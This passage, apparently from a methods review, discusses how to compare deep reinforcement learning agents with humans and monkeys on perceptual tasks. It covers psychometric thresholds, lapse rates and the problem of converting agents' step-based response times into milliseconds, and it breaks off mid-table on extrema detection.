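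A threshold is easier to interpret because it is measured in units of the stimulus. If a monkey reaches 75% correct at 6.4% coherence and an agent reaches it at 12.8%, the agent needs twice as large a share of coherent dots, whatever reward each received for a correct answer. The shape of the whole curve is also useful. Leibo and colleagues point out that a flat curve means the property the experimenter varied has no effect on performance.

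But if subjects choose when to answer, their thresholds depend on how long they wait as well as how well they see. In the drift diffusion model, doubling the distance between the bounds halves the threshold. The average observer in Palmer and colleagues' experiment would drop from 3.7% to 1.8% coherence just by waiting for more evidence. Experimenters can limit this problem by fixing how long the dots stay on the screen, or by measuring each subject's threshold at several response speeds.

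### How Psychlab's staircase works

Psychlab's staircase is equally likely to present a base trial at the subject's current level, an advance trial at the next harder level, or a probe trial at a random level up to and including the current one. For a subject at level 4, a third of the trials are therefore at level 5, five twelfths are at level 4, and one twelfth are at each of the three easier levels.

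The software moves a subject to a higher level if it gets at least 75% of advance trials right, and to a lower level if it gets less than 50% of base trials right. The number of trials used for each decision equals the current level. At level 4, a subject moves up if it gets at least three of four advance trials right, and down if it gets fewer than two of four base trials right. When a task varies two properties, such as size and contrast, the software keeps a separate level for each and advances them one at a time.

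A subject that guesses has a 31% chance of getting at least three of the four trials right, so the level it reaches is a poor estimate of its threshold. Pooling the trials from many episodes and plotting accuracy at each level gives a better estimate, and the probe trials help by adding data at the easier levels.

Other staircases settle at other accuracies. *Psychophysics with children* (Manning, Jones and colleagues, 2018) used one that makes the task harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after any error. It settles at 70.7% correct, where the probability of two correct answers in a row is 0.707 squared, or about 0.5. Two laboratories that simply average the levels their staircases visited may therefore report different points on the curve.

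### Guesses and lapses

To estimate a threshold from pooled trials, researchers fit a psychometric function with separate terms for guesses and lapses. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry* gives a common form, which can be written as

P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x)

F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/s))

Here x is the stimulus strength and P(x) is the share of correct answers. F is a logistic curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and reaches one half at its midpoint m. The slope unit s sets how gradually it climbs. The guess rate γ is the accuracy of a subject that sees nothing, which is 0.5 in a two-choice task. The lapse rate λ is the error rate that remains however strong the stimulus is.

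Without lapses, accuracy reaches 75% at the midpoint of the logistic function F, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With a lapse rate of 0.10, accuracy levels off at 90%, and reaching 75% requires 0.5 + 0.4 × F = 0.75, so F must be 0.625. The function reaches that value ln(0.625/0.375), or about 0.51, slope units above the midpoint.

Suppose two monkeys have identical motion vision, with a midpoint of 12.8% coherence and a slope unit of half a doubling of coherence, but only one of them lapses.

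| Coherence | Monkey that never lapses | Monkey with a lapse rate of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 50.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| 6.4% | 56.0% | 54.8% |
| 12.8% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| 25.6% | 94.0% | 85.2% |
| 51.2% | 99.1% | 89.3% |

The second monkey reaches 75% correct only at about 15.3% coherence, so its threshold is 19% higher and its vision seems worse than it is. Comparing midpoints would avoid this mistake if the experimenter has estimated the lapse rate well.

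Papers also use "lapse rate" for two different quantities. In the formula above, it is the share of errors on very easy trials. In *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function*, a lapse is a trial on which the subject answers at random, and half of those answers are correct by luck. A 10% lapse rate in this second sense produces errors on only 5% of easy trials and moves the 75% point by 0.22 slope units, compared with 0.51 in the first sense.

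Ignoring lapses can even produce impossible results. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) trained 17 rats to judge whether a series of flashes, clicks or both was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. Having both senses should help, but only up to a mathematical limit set by how precise each sense is alone. The rats appeared to beat this limit when the researchers fitted curves without lapses or capped lapse rates at 10%. The rats actually lapsed on 17% of trials with flashes, 21% with clicks and 6% with both. When each condition had its own unrestricted lapse rate, performance was indistinguishable from the limit.

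How much lapses raise a threshold also depends on how the experimenter calculates it. Manning and colleagues simulated an observer whose true threshold for telling two speeds apart was 0.97 degrees per second. When they estimated the threshold by fitting a full curve, making the observer answer randomly on a quarter of trials raised it by 0.18 to 0.26 degrees per second. Some estimates taken directly from an adaptive procedure rose much more. In their real data, children aged six and seven had thresholds about 0.8 degrees per second higher than adults, so inattention on a quarter of trials could explain only about a quarter of the difference. A similar simulation would show whether a monkey's lapses could account for its apparent disadvantage against an agent.

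Very easy "catch" trials are a direct check for lapses, but many are needed. Manning and colleagues included 16 in each procedure. A subject that answers randomly on 10% of trials would still have a 44% chance of getting all 16 right.

The check for lapses may also differ between species. *Spectral-temporal processing of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans* (van der Willigen, Versnel and van Opstal, 2023) measured the faintest tones that monkeys and people could hear. About 35% of the monkeys' trials were easy catch trials, compared with 5% of the people's, because frequent rewards kept the monkeys motivated. The researchers discarded any staircase run with more than 10% lapses. This makes the thresholds more trustworthy, but the remaining runs can't show how often each species normally lapses.

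### What causes a lapse?

People also lapse. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* estimates that its human subjects guessed on about 10% of trials, based on their peak accuracy of about 95% on easy two-choice tasks. In *Temporal order judgment of multisensory stimuli in rat and human*, rats lapsed more than people at one end of the curve but not at the other, so a single lapse rate for each species would not have shown where they differed.

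Some lapses may be exploration, in which a subject tries another answer in case it now brings more reward, rather than inattention, which is the more obvious explanation. Pisupati and colleagues tested this in rats by changing the size or probability of the reward for one of the two answers. Only the lapses associated with that answer changed. If the rats had been ignoring the stimulus on some trials, the change should have affected their guesses in both directions.

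Ebitz, Sleezer and colleagues (2019), in *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses*, found similar evidence in two macaques doing a card-sorting task with changing rules. In sessions with more lapses just before a rule change, the monkeys were less likely to keep using the old rule afterwards (correlation −0.52). This fits exploration better than tiredness as an explanation for the lapses, though the correlation was significant in only one monkey when the researchers analysed each animal's sessions separately.

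A monkey's lapse rate may therefore depend partly on its rewards and on what it learned from earlier tasks. In comparisons with agents, the lapse rate is worth reporting as well as correcting for.

### Removing an agent's response noise

Experimenters can turn off much of an agent's randomness. During training, the agent in Wispinski and colleagues' experiment chose its actions at random, according to probabilities set by its network. In the final test, it always took the most probable action. If the network gave "right" a probability of 0.8 and "left" 0.2, the agent would answer "left" a fifth of the time during training but never in the final test.

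The difference between sampling actions and always taking the most probable one can grow over a trial, because the agent chooses again at every step. Suppose an agent should wait for 30 steps but has a 1% chance of answering too soon at each one. It would answer too soon on 26% of trials if it sampled its actions, and on none if it always took the most probable one. Animals can't switch off their own response noise, so an agent tested without sampling will tend to have fewer lapses and a smoother curve.

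Wispinski and colleagues fitted logistic curves to accuracy across coherences. The curves accounted for 99.8% of the variation for agents with a simulated arm and 95.7% for people. Some of this difference must come from the number of trials, because each person contributed about 47 trials per coherence after exclusions, while each agent did 1,000. At a true accuracy of 75%, chance alone would typically move a person's score by about 6 percentage points and an agent's by 1.4. A fairer comparison would draw 47 trials per coherence from each agent's results and fit the curve again.

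Testing the same agent under both action rules would also help. Always taking the most probable action is a reasonable way to diagnose what the network can do. For modeling a monkey, drawing actions at random according to their probabilities has the advantage of being closer to how the agent behaved while learning, but the amount of randomness depends partly on training settings that nobody chose to match a monkey.

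### Glass patterns

UNREAL and the human observer had nearly the same threshold in Psychlab's Glass pattern task. A Glass pattern consists of many pairs of dots. In the circular version, each pair lies along the edge of an imaginary circle, and all the circles share a centre. Together the pairs give a strong impression of a whirl, although no single pair looks circular.

On each trial, the subject saw a circular pattern and a random one and had to pick the circular one. Leibo and colleagues made the task harder by adding random dots, which lowered the coherence (the share of dots belonging to the circular pattern). With white or black dots on a grey background, both UNREAL and the person rose above 75% correct at a coherence of about 0.5. Both saw the patterns at 84 by 84 pixels.

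Neither the humans nor the agent could reliably detect the pattern when each pair consisted of one white and one black dot. Psychologists already knew that people have this difficulty, but Leibo and colleagues thought theirs was probably the first report of it in an artificial system not built to reproduce it.

The matching thresholds are surprising because UNREAL had worse acuity than the person. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the agent misjudged many individual pairs but could still see the whole pattern by combining them all, though they didn't test this explanation. The shared failure is more informative than the matching thresholds, because both thresholds could be near 0.5 by coincidence, while mixed pairs could easily have affected only one of the subjects. Macaques can see Glass patterns from about 16 weeks of age, according to *Development of radial frequency pattern perception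 in macaque monkeys*, so an experimenter could give this task to agents, humans and monkeys.

### Do subjects make the same mistakes?

Two subjects can have the same threshold and still get different trials wrong. To check for this, an experimenter has to give them the same trials and compare their errors one condition at a time.

Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022), in *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, used a game called M-Pong. A ball crosses the screen, sometimes bouncing off a wall, and disappears behind a large rectangle. The player moves a paddle up or down to meet the ball where it should come out. Twelve people and two monkeys played, and the researchers also trained several hundred recurrent networks. The networks learned from the correct final position rather than from reward, so they were not deep RL agents.

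The task had 200 conditions, each with its own starting position and velocity for the ball. For each condition, the researchers calculated how far above or below the ball the paddle ended up on average. This gave 200 errors for people, 200 for monkeys and 200 for each network. They then measured how strongly these sets of errors correlated, after removing the effect of where the ball went. Without that step, any two competent players would look similar, because both move the paddle to roughly the right place.

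The monkeys' errors had a corrected correlation of 0.89 with the people's. Two additional people matched the original group at 0.95, the highest value one could reasonably expect. Most of the networks resembled people less than the monkeys did.

Overall accuracy accounted for only about 1% of the variation between networks in how closely their errors resembled human errors. How well the ball's hidden position could be read from a network's internal activity accounted for 36%. An experimenter who picked the network with overall accuracy closest to that of humans would therefore have had little reason to expect humanlike errors.

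The human list combines results from different people, since each person did only 50 to 100 of the conditions. The 0.95 ceiling also depends on just two people, who played with a narrower paddle. Still, this is much stronger evidence of similarity than matching average scores, because the species could have differed on any of the 200 conditions.

The same method would work for the dot task if the experimenter saved a set of dot movies and showed each one many times to every subject. Two subjects who are each right on 75% of trials, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of trials by chance. Only agreement above that level suggests that they tend to make errors on the same movies.

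### Predicting what people do in arcade games

Errors can't be matched trial by trial in an arcade game, because the game isn't divided into trials. Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2025), in *Advances in deep reinforcement learning enable better predictions of human behavior*, instead tried to predict people's key presses from moment to moment. They recorded 23 people playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Enduro, a racing game, although two did not play Breakout well enough to be included.

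The researchers used three deep Q-networks, which are deep RL agents that estimate how much future reward each action will bring. They showed each network videos of what a person had seen and recorded its estimates. They then trained a statistical model on six sessions to predict that person's key presses from the estimates, and tested it on the seventh. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and actual key presses.

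| Network | Game scores compared with people's | Breakout | Space Invaders | Enduro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, a 2015 design | Similar or slightly lower | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Ape-X | Higher | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| SEED, which has a recurrent layer | Higher | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

SEED gave the best predictions in every game, although the baseline's scores were closer to people's. Here, too, a human-level score was a poor guide to human-like behaviour. But Ape-X's predictions tended to improve as its scores rose during training, most clearly in Breakout.

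These correlations don't show that SEED plays like a person. The statistical model fitted the network's estimates to each player separately, so the estimates only had to contain information about what the player would do. When the agents themselves played, they made many unnecessary movements where people tended to do nothing. Even networks with almost no training predicted players' actions better than chance.

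The correlations are also modest. The highest, 0.48, corresponds to 23% of the variation in key presses, even after the researchers smoothed both series over most of a second. SEED also had an advantage in the fitting, because it supplied estimates for all 18 possible joystick actions, while the others supplied them only for the actions each game uses. Its memory seems to have mattered more, because its predictions fell to about the level of the other two when the researchers stopped it from storing past information.

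### How many subjects are enough?

Rajalingham and colleagues recorded 52,837 trials from two monkeys, which is plenty for measuring those two animals but gives little information about how macaques vary. If thresholds differ between monkeys with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points of coherence, the average of two monkeys has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and more trials from the same two animals will not reduce it. If only half of all macaques showed some effect, two randomly chosen animals would both show it a quarter of the time.

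Psychlab tested a single human observer. That is enough for the acuity result, because if one person can see the gap in a ring, the image contains the information. But it doesn't establish that people and UNREAL have the same threshold for Glass patterns, since another person's threshold might be 0.3 or 0.7. The observer was also an author, who may approach an experiment differently from a volunteer who doesn't know its purpose.

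With agents, researchers must also decide what counts as an individual. They usually train the same design several times with different random seeds, numbers that determine the network's initial connections and the random events during training. Wispinski and colleagues trained ten agents, each with a different seed, on each main version of their task. The ten that answered by selecting an action averaged 93.3% correct, with a standard error of 0.37 percentage points.

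That small standard error means that the same design, trained again in the same way, would probably score about the same. It doesn't show how a different network or training algorithm would do, because all ten agents had the same layers, learning rule and discount factor. Training more of these agents would shrink the standard error without providing any information about other designs. The 13 people in the same study, by contrast, differed in their genes, upbringing and experience, though they were all university students aged about 19.

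Rajalingham and colleagues varied the type and number of units in their networks, the form of the input and the training goal. This supports a broader conclusion than retraining the same network with different seeds would, although all their networks were small and recurrent. By contrast, Haberland and colleagues studied 23 people but apparently trained each network only once. Their result is therefore likely to hold for other players, but a second training run of SEED or Ape-X might have given different correlations.

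The number of subjects should match the claim. One trained agent is enough to diagnose that agent, but a claim about its design requires several training seeds. A claim about deep RL agents in general requires several designs, just as a claim about people requires more than one person. It also helps to plot every person, monkey and agent separately, because an average of two monkeys may describe neither of them.

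## Comparing response times measured in steps and in milliseconds

Accuracy is a share of trials for every subject, but the unit of response time differs. Laboratories time people and monkeys in milliseconds, while an agent's response time is usually the number of steps between the start of the stimulus and the agent's answer.

The simulation normally waits while the agent computes. If one computer takes 2 milliseconds to run the network and another takes 200, the agent still answers at the same step. Its response time is therefore the number of observations it received before answering.

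A person can't pause the simulation in this way, so halving the number of steps per second halves the number of steps in a human response of the same duration. The agent receives the same images in the same order at either rate and can answer at the same step. If the experimenter instead keeps the dots moving at the same speed per second, they move twice as far in each step at the slower rate. The number of steps the agent takes to respond may then change, but there is no reason to expect it to halve exactly.

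Computing time does matter when the environment keeps changing while the agent computes. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (2018) describes a robot arm that had to stop as soon as a person pressed a button, before the arm crushed an egg. The researchers added 50 milliseconds to each cycle to imitate a longer learning update. With a standard algorithm, the arm stopped late by roughly the length of the update plus this delay, but it stopped almost at once with a version that acted before updating. Response times from such a robot are in real milliseconds, but they depend partly on how its program is written.

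### What a human response time includes

Every human response time includes delays before and after the decision. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites an estimate that motion signals take about 100 milliseconds to travel from the light-sensitive cells of the eye to higher visual areas of the brain. After deciding, the person has to move an eye, a finger or a mouse, and the monitor and mouse add small delays. An agent that receives the image as numbers and picks "left" from a list has none of these delays. Other agents have movement delays. UNREAL had to turn its gaze to a target, and some of Wispinski and colleagues' agents had to move a simulated arm.

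People can take longer to give an answer than to decide on it. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) compares a network with people who labelled photographs by clicking on one of ten labels arranged around the image. People typically took 1 to 2 seconds, and finding the label and moving the mouse plausibly took about one second of that. The paper compares their times with the network's by rank correlation, which measures only whether the images that took people longer also tended to take the network longer. Among the 60% of images that people labelled fastest, the correlation was 0.15, a real but weak agreement.

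The drift diffusion model combines all these delays into non-decision time. *Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Physiological Signals* (2024) points out that behaviour alone reveals only their total. If a person's non-decision time is 350 milliseconds, response times can't show how much of it was taken up by seeing and how much by moving.

### Changing the unit of time

The drift diffusion model shows what happens to a decision when only the unit of time changes. With bounds at +A and −A, an average drift of v per unit of time, and noise of strength s, it predicts

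P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2Av/s²))

mean decision time = (A / v) × tanh(Av/s²)

*Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) gives the same formulas in different symbols. Setting s = 1 and v = kC turns them into the formulas that Palmer and colleagues used.

If an experimenter measures time in steps instead of seconds, with n steps per second, the drift per step is v/n and the variance of the noise per step is s²/n. Accuracy and the tanh factor in the mean decision time depend only on Av/s², where n cancels, so neither changes. But A/v becomes nA/v, so the mean decision time in steps is n times the number of seconds.

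For example, for the average observer in Palmer and colleagues' experiment at 6.4% coherence, A is 0.71, v is 1.34 per second and s is 1. The model then predicts 87% correct and a mean decision time of 0.39 seconds. At 60 steps per second, v is 0.0224 per step and s² is 0.0167. The model still predicts 87% correct, and the mean decision time is 23.5 steps.

For a person, n is the speed of the simulation, but nobody knows the right value for an agent. Even if a step represents 17 milliseconds of dot motion, one pass through the network may do more or less than a brain does in that time. We therefore can't say whether an agent that decides in 12 steps is faster or slower than a person who decides in 300 milliseconds.

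Dividing one response time by another removes the unknown n, but non-decision time can still distort the result. For example, a person and an agent with the same decision process can have different ratios between their response times on hard and easy versions of the dot task.

| | Easy | Hard | Hard divided by easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's decision time | 0.20 s | 0.60 s | 3 |
| Person's response time, with 0.35 s of non-decision time | 0.55 s | 0.95 s | 1.73 |
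| Agent's response time, with no such delay | 12 steps | 36 steps | 3 |

Comparing the response times directly would suggest that difficulty slows the agent much more than the person. Subtracting the non-decision time corrects this, but only if the estimate is accurate. Subtracting 0.30 seconds instead of 0.35 gives a ratio of 2.6 for the person, and subtracting 0.40 gives 3.7.

The experimenter can avoid the subtraction by plotting the person's mean response time against the agent's at each level of difficulty. If their decision times differ only in the unit, the points lie on a straight line. Testing this takes at least three levels, because any two points lie on a line. The slope is the length of one agent step in human time, and the line meets the vertical axis at the non-decision time. In the example, the slope is 16.7 milliseconds per step and the intercept is 350 milliseconds.

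The next table applies this reasoning to the quantities that papers often report. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and skewness measures how much longer the tail of slow responses is than the tail of fast ones.

| Quantity | Does the length of a step affect it? | Does a constant delay affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response time | Yes | Yes |
| Difference between two conditions | Yes | No |
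| Ratio of two conditions | No | Yes |
| Ratio of two differences | No | No |
| Direction of an effect, or order of conditions | No | No |
| Coefficient of variation | No | Yes |
| Skewness | No | No |

Researchers can therefore compare directions, orders and shapes directly, and ratios after removing the non-decision time. Leibo and colleagues' rule that only qualitative comparisons are acceptable is a little stricter than necessary. It is still a sensible default, because the ratios in the table depend on the delay being constant, and human delays vary from trial to trial.

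### Estimating non-decision time

Researchers usually estimate non-decision time by fitting the diffusion model to accuracy and response times together. Srivastava and colleagues suggest a simple check. When the motion is so weak that the drift is almost zero, and the subject favours neither answer, the model's decision times have a coefficient of variation of √(2/3), or about 0.82. A constant delay raises the mean without changing the standard deviation, so it lowers the coefficient. The experimenter can subtract longer and longer delays from the response times until the coefficient reaches 0.82.

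For the same average observer at 0% coherence, the model predicts a mean response time of 851 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 412 milliseconds, a coefficient of variation of 0.48. Subtracting the observer's non-decision time of 347 milliseconds from the mean raises the coefficient to 0.82.

The check assumes that the bounds stay fixed. Falling bounds cut off the slowest decisions, which reduces the coefficient and would make the non-decision time look longer than it is. This matters here because falling bounds fitted the data from Palmer and colleagues' observers better than fixed ones did. Srivastava and colleagues propose a similar check for very easy trials that uses skewness, but skewness takes a great many trials to measure. Their simulated estimates of it had not settled after 10,000 trials.

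Subtraction also assumes that seeing, deciding and moving happen one after another. Dmochowski and Norcia (2015), in *Cortical Components of Reaction-Time during Perceptual Decisions in Humans*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people did the random-dot motion task. They found three sources of activity that built up until the response. Only one, over the parietal cortex, depended on the strength of the motion. The other two seemed to come from the motor system, but were already related to response time while evidence was still accumulating. People apparently prepare the movement while they decide, so the model's non-decision time is not a separate period in the brain. Subtracting it may still work well enough for comparing conditions if the overlap is similar in all of them.

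### Visual search

Psychlab's visual search task produced a difference in response times that doesn't depend on these corrections. The subject looks for a target among other items, and the experimenter varies the number of items. In colour search or orientation search, a single feature identifies the target, as with a pink bar among green ones. In conjunction search, only a combination of features identifies it, as with a vertical pink bar among horizontal pink bars and vertical green ones.

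In colour and orientation search, Leibo and colleagues' human observer found the target equally fast however many items were on the screen. In conjunction search, the observer's response time rose linearly with the number of items. UNREAL's response time did not change with the number of items in any of the three types of search.

If response time in steps stays flat as items are added, it will also be flat in milliseconds, whatever the step length and whatever constant delay is added. The person's increase of about 50 milliseconds per item would be three steps at 60 steps per second, so counting steps was precise enough to detect an effect of that size.

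Leibo and colleagues had expected UNREAL's result because its convolutional network processes the whole image in one pass. Some filters can respond to pink and others to vertical edges, and a later layer can combine the two at every position at once. The network can therefore locate the vertical pink bar in the same number of passes whether there are two items or twenty. Even if extra items required more computation, the simulation would pause until it finished, so the agent's response time would not increase.

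The human result is harder to explain. Leibo and colleagues wonder why evolution did not produce the parallel solution for conjunctions when it seems to have produced one for single features. Slow search may simply be a limitation of human vision, or it may reflect something about brains that is not yet understood. Researchers could explore this by giving an agent sharp vision only near the centre of its gaze, so that it had to look at the items one after another. Its step count should then rise with the number of items, since each look takes at least one step.

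### Giving an agent a human delay

Experimenters can also add the missing delay to the agent. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum did this in *At Human Speed* (2018) for agents that play the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee. An earlier agent, described in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), reacted within two frames, or 33 milliseconds, while people need more than 200 milliseconds. The main criticism of that agent was that it reacted unrealistically fast.

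In the later study, each action the agent chose joined the back of a queue, and the game carried out the action at the front. At 60 frames per second, a 15-frame delay lasts 250 milliseconds, about the average human reaction time. Firoiu and colleagues considered 12 frames the shortest plausible delay for a human.

The delays made the agents perform much worse. The researchers trained agents on six Atari games with delays of up to 333 milliseconds. Longer delays clearly lowered scores in five of the games, while results in the sixth, Ms. Pacman, were mixed. Delayed agents also learned the fighting game more slowly and ended up with lower scores. A delayed agent has to choose an action without knowing what the situation will be when the game carries it out.

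People face the same problem, and their brains seem to deal with it by predicting where moving things will be. So Firoiu and colleagues gave their agents a network that predicted the state of the game at the moment the action would take effect. They tested the agents against Professor Pro, the top player in the UK. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, an agent without prediction lost all six of its games, while one with prediction won three of eight. With a delay of 233 milliseconds, an agent with prediction won two of seven. These are very few games, but agents with full prediction also clearly beat those without it when they played each other.

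A delay of this kind makes sense in a ranking meant to reward good decisions rather than fast reflexes, but it is less useful for modelling response times. In the dot task, nothing that happens during the delay can make the answer wrong, so a fixed queue mostly adds a constant to the response time. A queue of 21 steps would turn the agent's 12 and 36 steps in the earlier example into 33 and 57, giving a ratio of 1.73, the same as the person's. But the experimenter would have chosen the queue length to produce that match, so it would not be evidence for the agent as a model. A fixed queue also lacks the variation of human delays.

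Running the network several times per frame measures an agent's response time more finely, but it doesn't make a step (one pass through the network) equivalent to any number of milliseconds in a brain. Wispinski and colleagues found no qualitative difference between agents that made one pass per frame and agents that made three. Papers should report both frames and steps, because a response after 12 frames takes 12 steps with one pass per frame and 36 with three.

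### Networks built to produce response times

Diffusion models describe human response times well but can't take an image as input, as *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* notes. Ordinary image classifiers accept any image but can't spend longer on the hard ones. Several groups have tried to combine the two approaches. Their networks learn from correct labels rather than reward, so they are not deep RL agents, but comparing their response times with those of humans raises the same problem of units.

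*The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) describes a network that processes the same image repeatedly. On each pass, it draws its connection strengths at random from distributions learned in training, so its output varies between passes. It adds up the output for each possible answer and responds when one total reaches a threshold. RTNet accumulates evidence with noise that comes from inside the network, whereas much of the noise in the dot task comes from the stimulus.

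Sixty people identified handwritten digits from 1 to 8, each shown in visual noise for 300 milliseconds. The researchers varied the amount of noise and asked for speed on some trials and accuracy on others. They then tested 60 trained copies of RTNet and of three other networks that can vary their response times. Response times are a better test of these networks than accuracy, because the researchers adjusted the noise and the thresholds to make each network about as accurate as the people.

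| | Unit of response time | Slower on difficult images | Prediction of people's response times, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Seconds | 60 of 60 | |
| RTNet | Noisy passes | 58 of 60 | 79.6% |
| BLNet | Sweeps through a recurrent network | 59 of 60 | 64.4% |
| MSDNet | Layers used before answering | 36 of 60 | 50.0% |
| CNet | Steps of signals spreading between layers | 23 of 60 | 20.3% |

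The last column is based on correlations across images, so it doesn't require converting passes or layers into seconds. "Best possible" is how well the average of the other people predicted each person. The correlations pool easy and difficult images, which makes prediction easier, but RTNet also predicted response times best within each condition.

People, RTNet, BLNet and CNet were slower when they made errors, but MSDNet was faster, a mismatch that no choice of unit could remove. People's response times were also more skewed on easy images and when they aimed for accuracy. Of the models, only RTNet showed both effects.

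RTNet's answers vary less than people's. When Rafiei and colleagues showed each image twice, people changed their answer for 36% of images and RTNet for 20%. A follow-up study, *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, reports that RTNet takes so much computation that the researchers could fit its main settings only to average human data, not each person's.

In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) use a recurrent network that processes a still image over many steps and gives an answer and a measure of its uncertainty at each step. They plot uncertainty against steps and use the area under the curve as the response time. If uncertainty stays at 1 for 10 steps and then drops to 0, the area is 10. If it stays at 1 for 30 steps before dropping, the area is 30. They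 use no human response times in training.

The network did four tasks, and the measure resembled human response times in several ways:

- In judging whether two dots lay on the same object, it rose when the dots were further apart or in a narrow part of the object, and its correlation with human times was 0.31.
- In predicting which basket a falling ball would land in, the correlation was also 0.31.
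- In deciding whether two points in a maze were connected, it rose with the length of the path, as human times do.
- In telling natural scenes from man-made ones, the correlation was 0.19.

A correlation of 0.31 means that the network accounts for only about 10% of the variation in human response times between images. People took longer on mazes with more T-junctions on the path, but the network did not. Goetschalckx and colleagues suspect that it can explore many paths at once, which would be much like UNREAL's parallel search. The network also failed to reproduce the irregular pattern of human times for the most ambiguous scenes. Because it never stops to respond, its measure can't show what happens when a subject chooses to answer sooner.

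How researchers define a response can also affect the result. In *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making*, a recurrent network counted as having responded once its two outputs had differed by more than 0.8 for three time points in a row. If this did not happen within 500 milliseconds of simulated time, the researchers recorded a response time of 600 milliseconds. If a fifth of the hardest trials ended this way and the rest averaged 350 milliseconds, the mean would be 400 milliseconds, but recording 1,000 instead of 600 would raise it to 480. In *Empirically Identifying and Computationally Modeling the Brain–Behavior Relationship for Human Scene Categorization*, the response time is the number of steps or layers a network needs to reach a chosen level of confidence, so it depends on that level.

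An advantage of deep RL agents is that nobody has to decide afterwards which moment counts as the response. The agent responds by taking an action at a particular step, and it has learned from reward when to take it.

### When the task itself is about time

In an interval-timing task, the stimulus and the response are both lengths of time. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues built one in Psychlab for *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, basing it closely on an experiment with people and monkeys. The agent looks at a central cross and sees two flashes, 10 to 100 frames apart (167 to 1,667 milliseconds at 60 frames per second). It then has to wait for the same length of time before looking at a target. It earns a reward if its wait is close enough to the interval between the flashes.

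This design avoids much of the clock problem because the same clock measures both intervals. An agent that sees a 60-frame interval and then waits 60 frames has a ratio of 1, and so does a person who sees a one-second interval and then waits one second.

Agents with a recurrent layer learned to reproduce the intervals almost perfectly, including intervals they had not been trained on. Activity in the layer rose steadily between the flashes and fell back during the wait, so it worked as a counter. Activity in the parietal cortex of monkeys looks similar during this kind of task.

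Surprisingly, agents without a recurrent layer, which had no internal memory to count with, also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. Deverett and colleagues found that these agents used their gaze to keep track of time. After the first flash, the agent moved its gaze along a fixed path, so the position of its gaze at the second flash indicated how much time had passed. Its gaze then followed another path that reached the target at about the right moment. In another study, rats that learned to time an interval also developed fixed sequences of movements that filled the interval.

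The agents without memory made more humanlike errors than the agents with it. Like people and monkeys, they waited too long for the shortest intervals and not long enough for the longest. Their waits also varied more for longer intervals. In people and animals, the standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to the interval, a pattern called scalar variability. Deverett and colleagues say that their agent approximates this, but its standard deviation grew with about the 0.7th power of the interval. Ignoring a constant in their formula, an interval four times as long would have 2.6 times the standard deviation, which is between the 4 times expected under scalar variability and the 2 times expected if each step added its own independent error.

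One difference between agents and animals remains even in this task. The simulation gives the agent exactly one observation per step, so it can learn to keep time by counting steps, while a person has no such regular signal. An experimenter could test how much this matters by running the simulation at 60 steps per second between the flashes and at 30 during the wait. A person who had learned to judge seconds would wait for about half as many steps as before. The agent would wait for the same number of steps, so its wait would last twice as long in real time as the interval it was meant to copy.

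## What a similar or different pattern of behaviour shows

Leibo and colleagues advise comparing response times only qualitatively. By that standard, a researcher can check whether a person and an agent both slow down as the dots get harder to judge, but should not compare how much each one slows down.

Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" performance, scoring as well as people do, from "human-like" behaviour, which means making similar errors, being uncertain about similar things and varying in similar ways. A program that proves theorems by methods no mathematician would use can be human-level without being human-like. Even human-like behaviour does not show how the subject produces it.

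Claims that two subjects have similar scores, similar patterns of behaviour or similar internal processes therefore each need separate evidence. Concluding that a subject lacks an ability because it failed a test is a further step, with its own problems.

### How much a shared pattern is worth

One objection to qualitative comparison is that some patterns are too common to mean much. Almost anything that can do the dot task will be faster and more accurate when the motion is strong, so an agent and a monkey that both show this pattern may have nothing else in common.

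A match in behaviour is weak evidence of a shared strategy if agents using other strategies would usually show the same pattern. Suppose a researcher thinks an agent is equally likely to accumulate evidence or to use some other strategy. If 99% of agents that accumulate evidence would show the pattern, and 90% of the others would too, then seeing it raises the probability that the agent accumulates evidence from 50% to only 52%. If the figures were 80% and 10%, seeing the pattern would raise that probability to 89%.

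Leibo and colleagues' advice deals with the problem of units, but the experimenter also has to choose predictions that differ between rival mechanisms. By that standard, UNREAL's humanlike failure with Glass patterns made of mixed black and white pairs was informative, and so were its flat response times in visual search.

### Adding up evidence or waiting for an extreme

The most important alternative to adding up evidence in the dot task is a strategy that Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020) call extrema detection in *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*. The subject looks at noisy motion samples one at a time, discards the weak ones, and answers as soon as a single sample is strong enough.

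Suppose each sample is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average that depends on the strength of rightward motion. The subject answers "right" at the first sample above 2.5 and "left" at the first one below −2.5.

| Average of the samples | Correct answers | Average number of samples before answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no net motion) | 50% | 81 |
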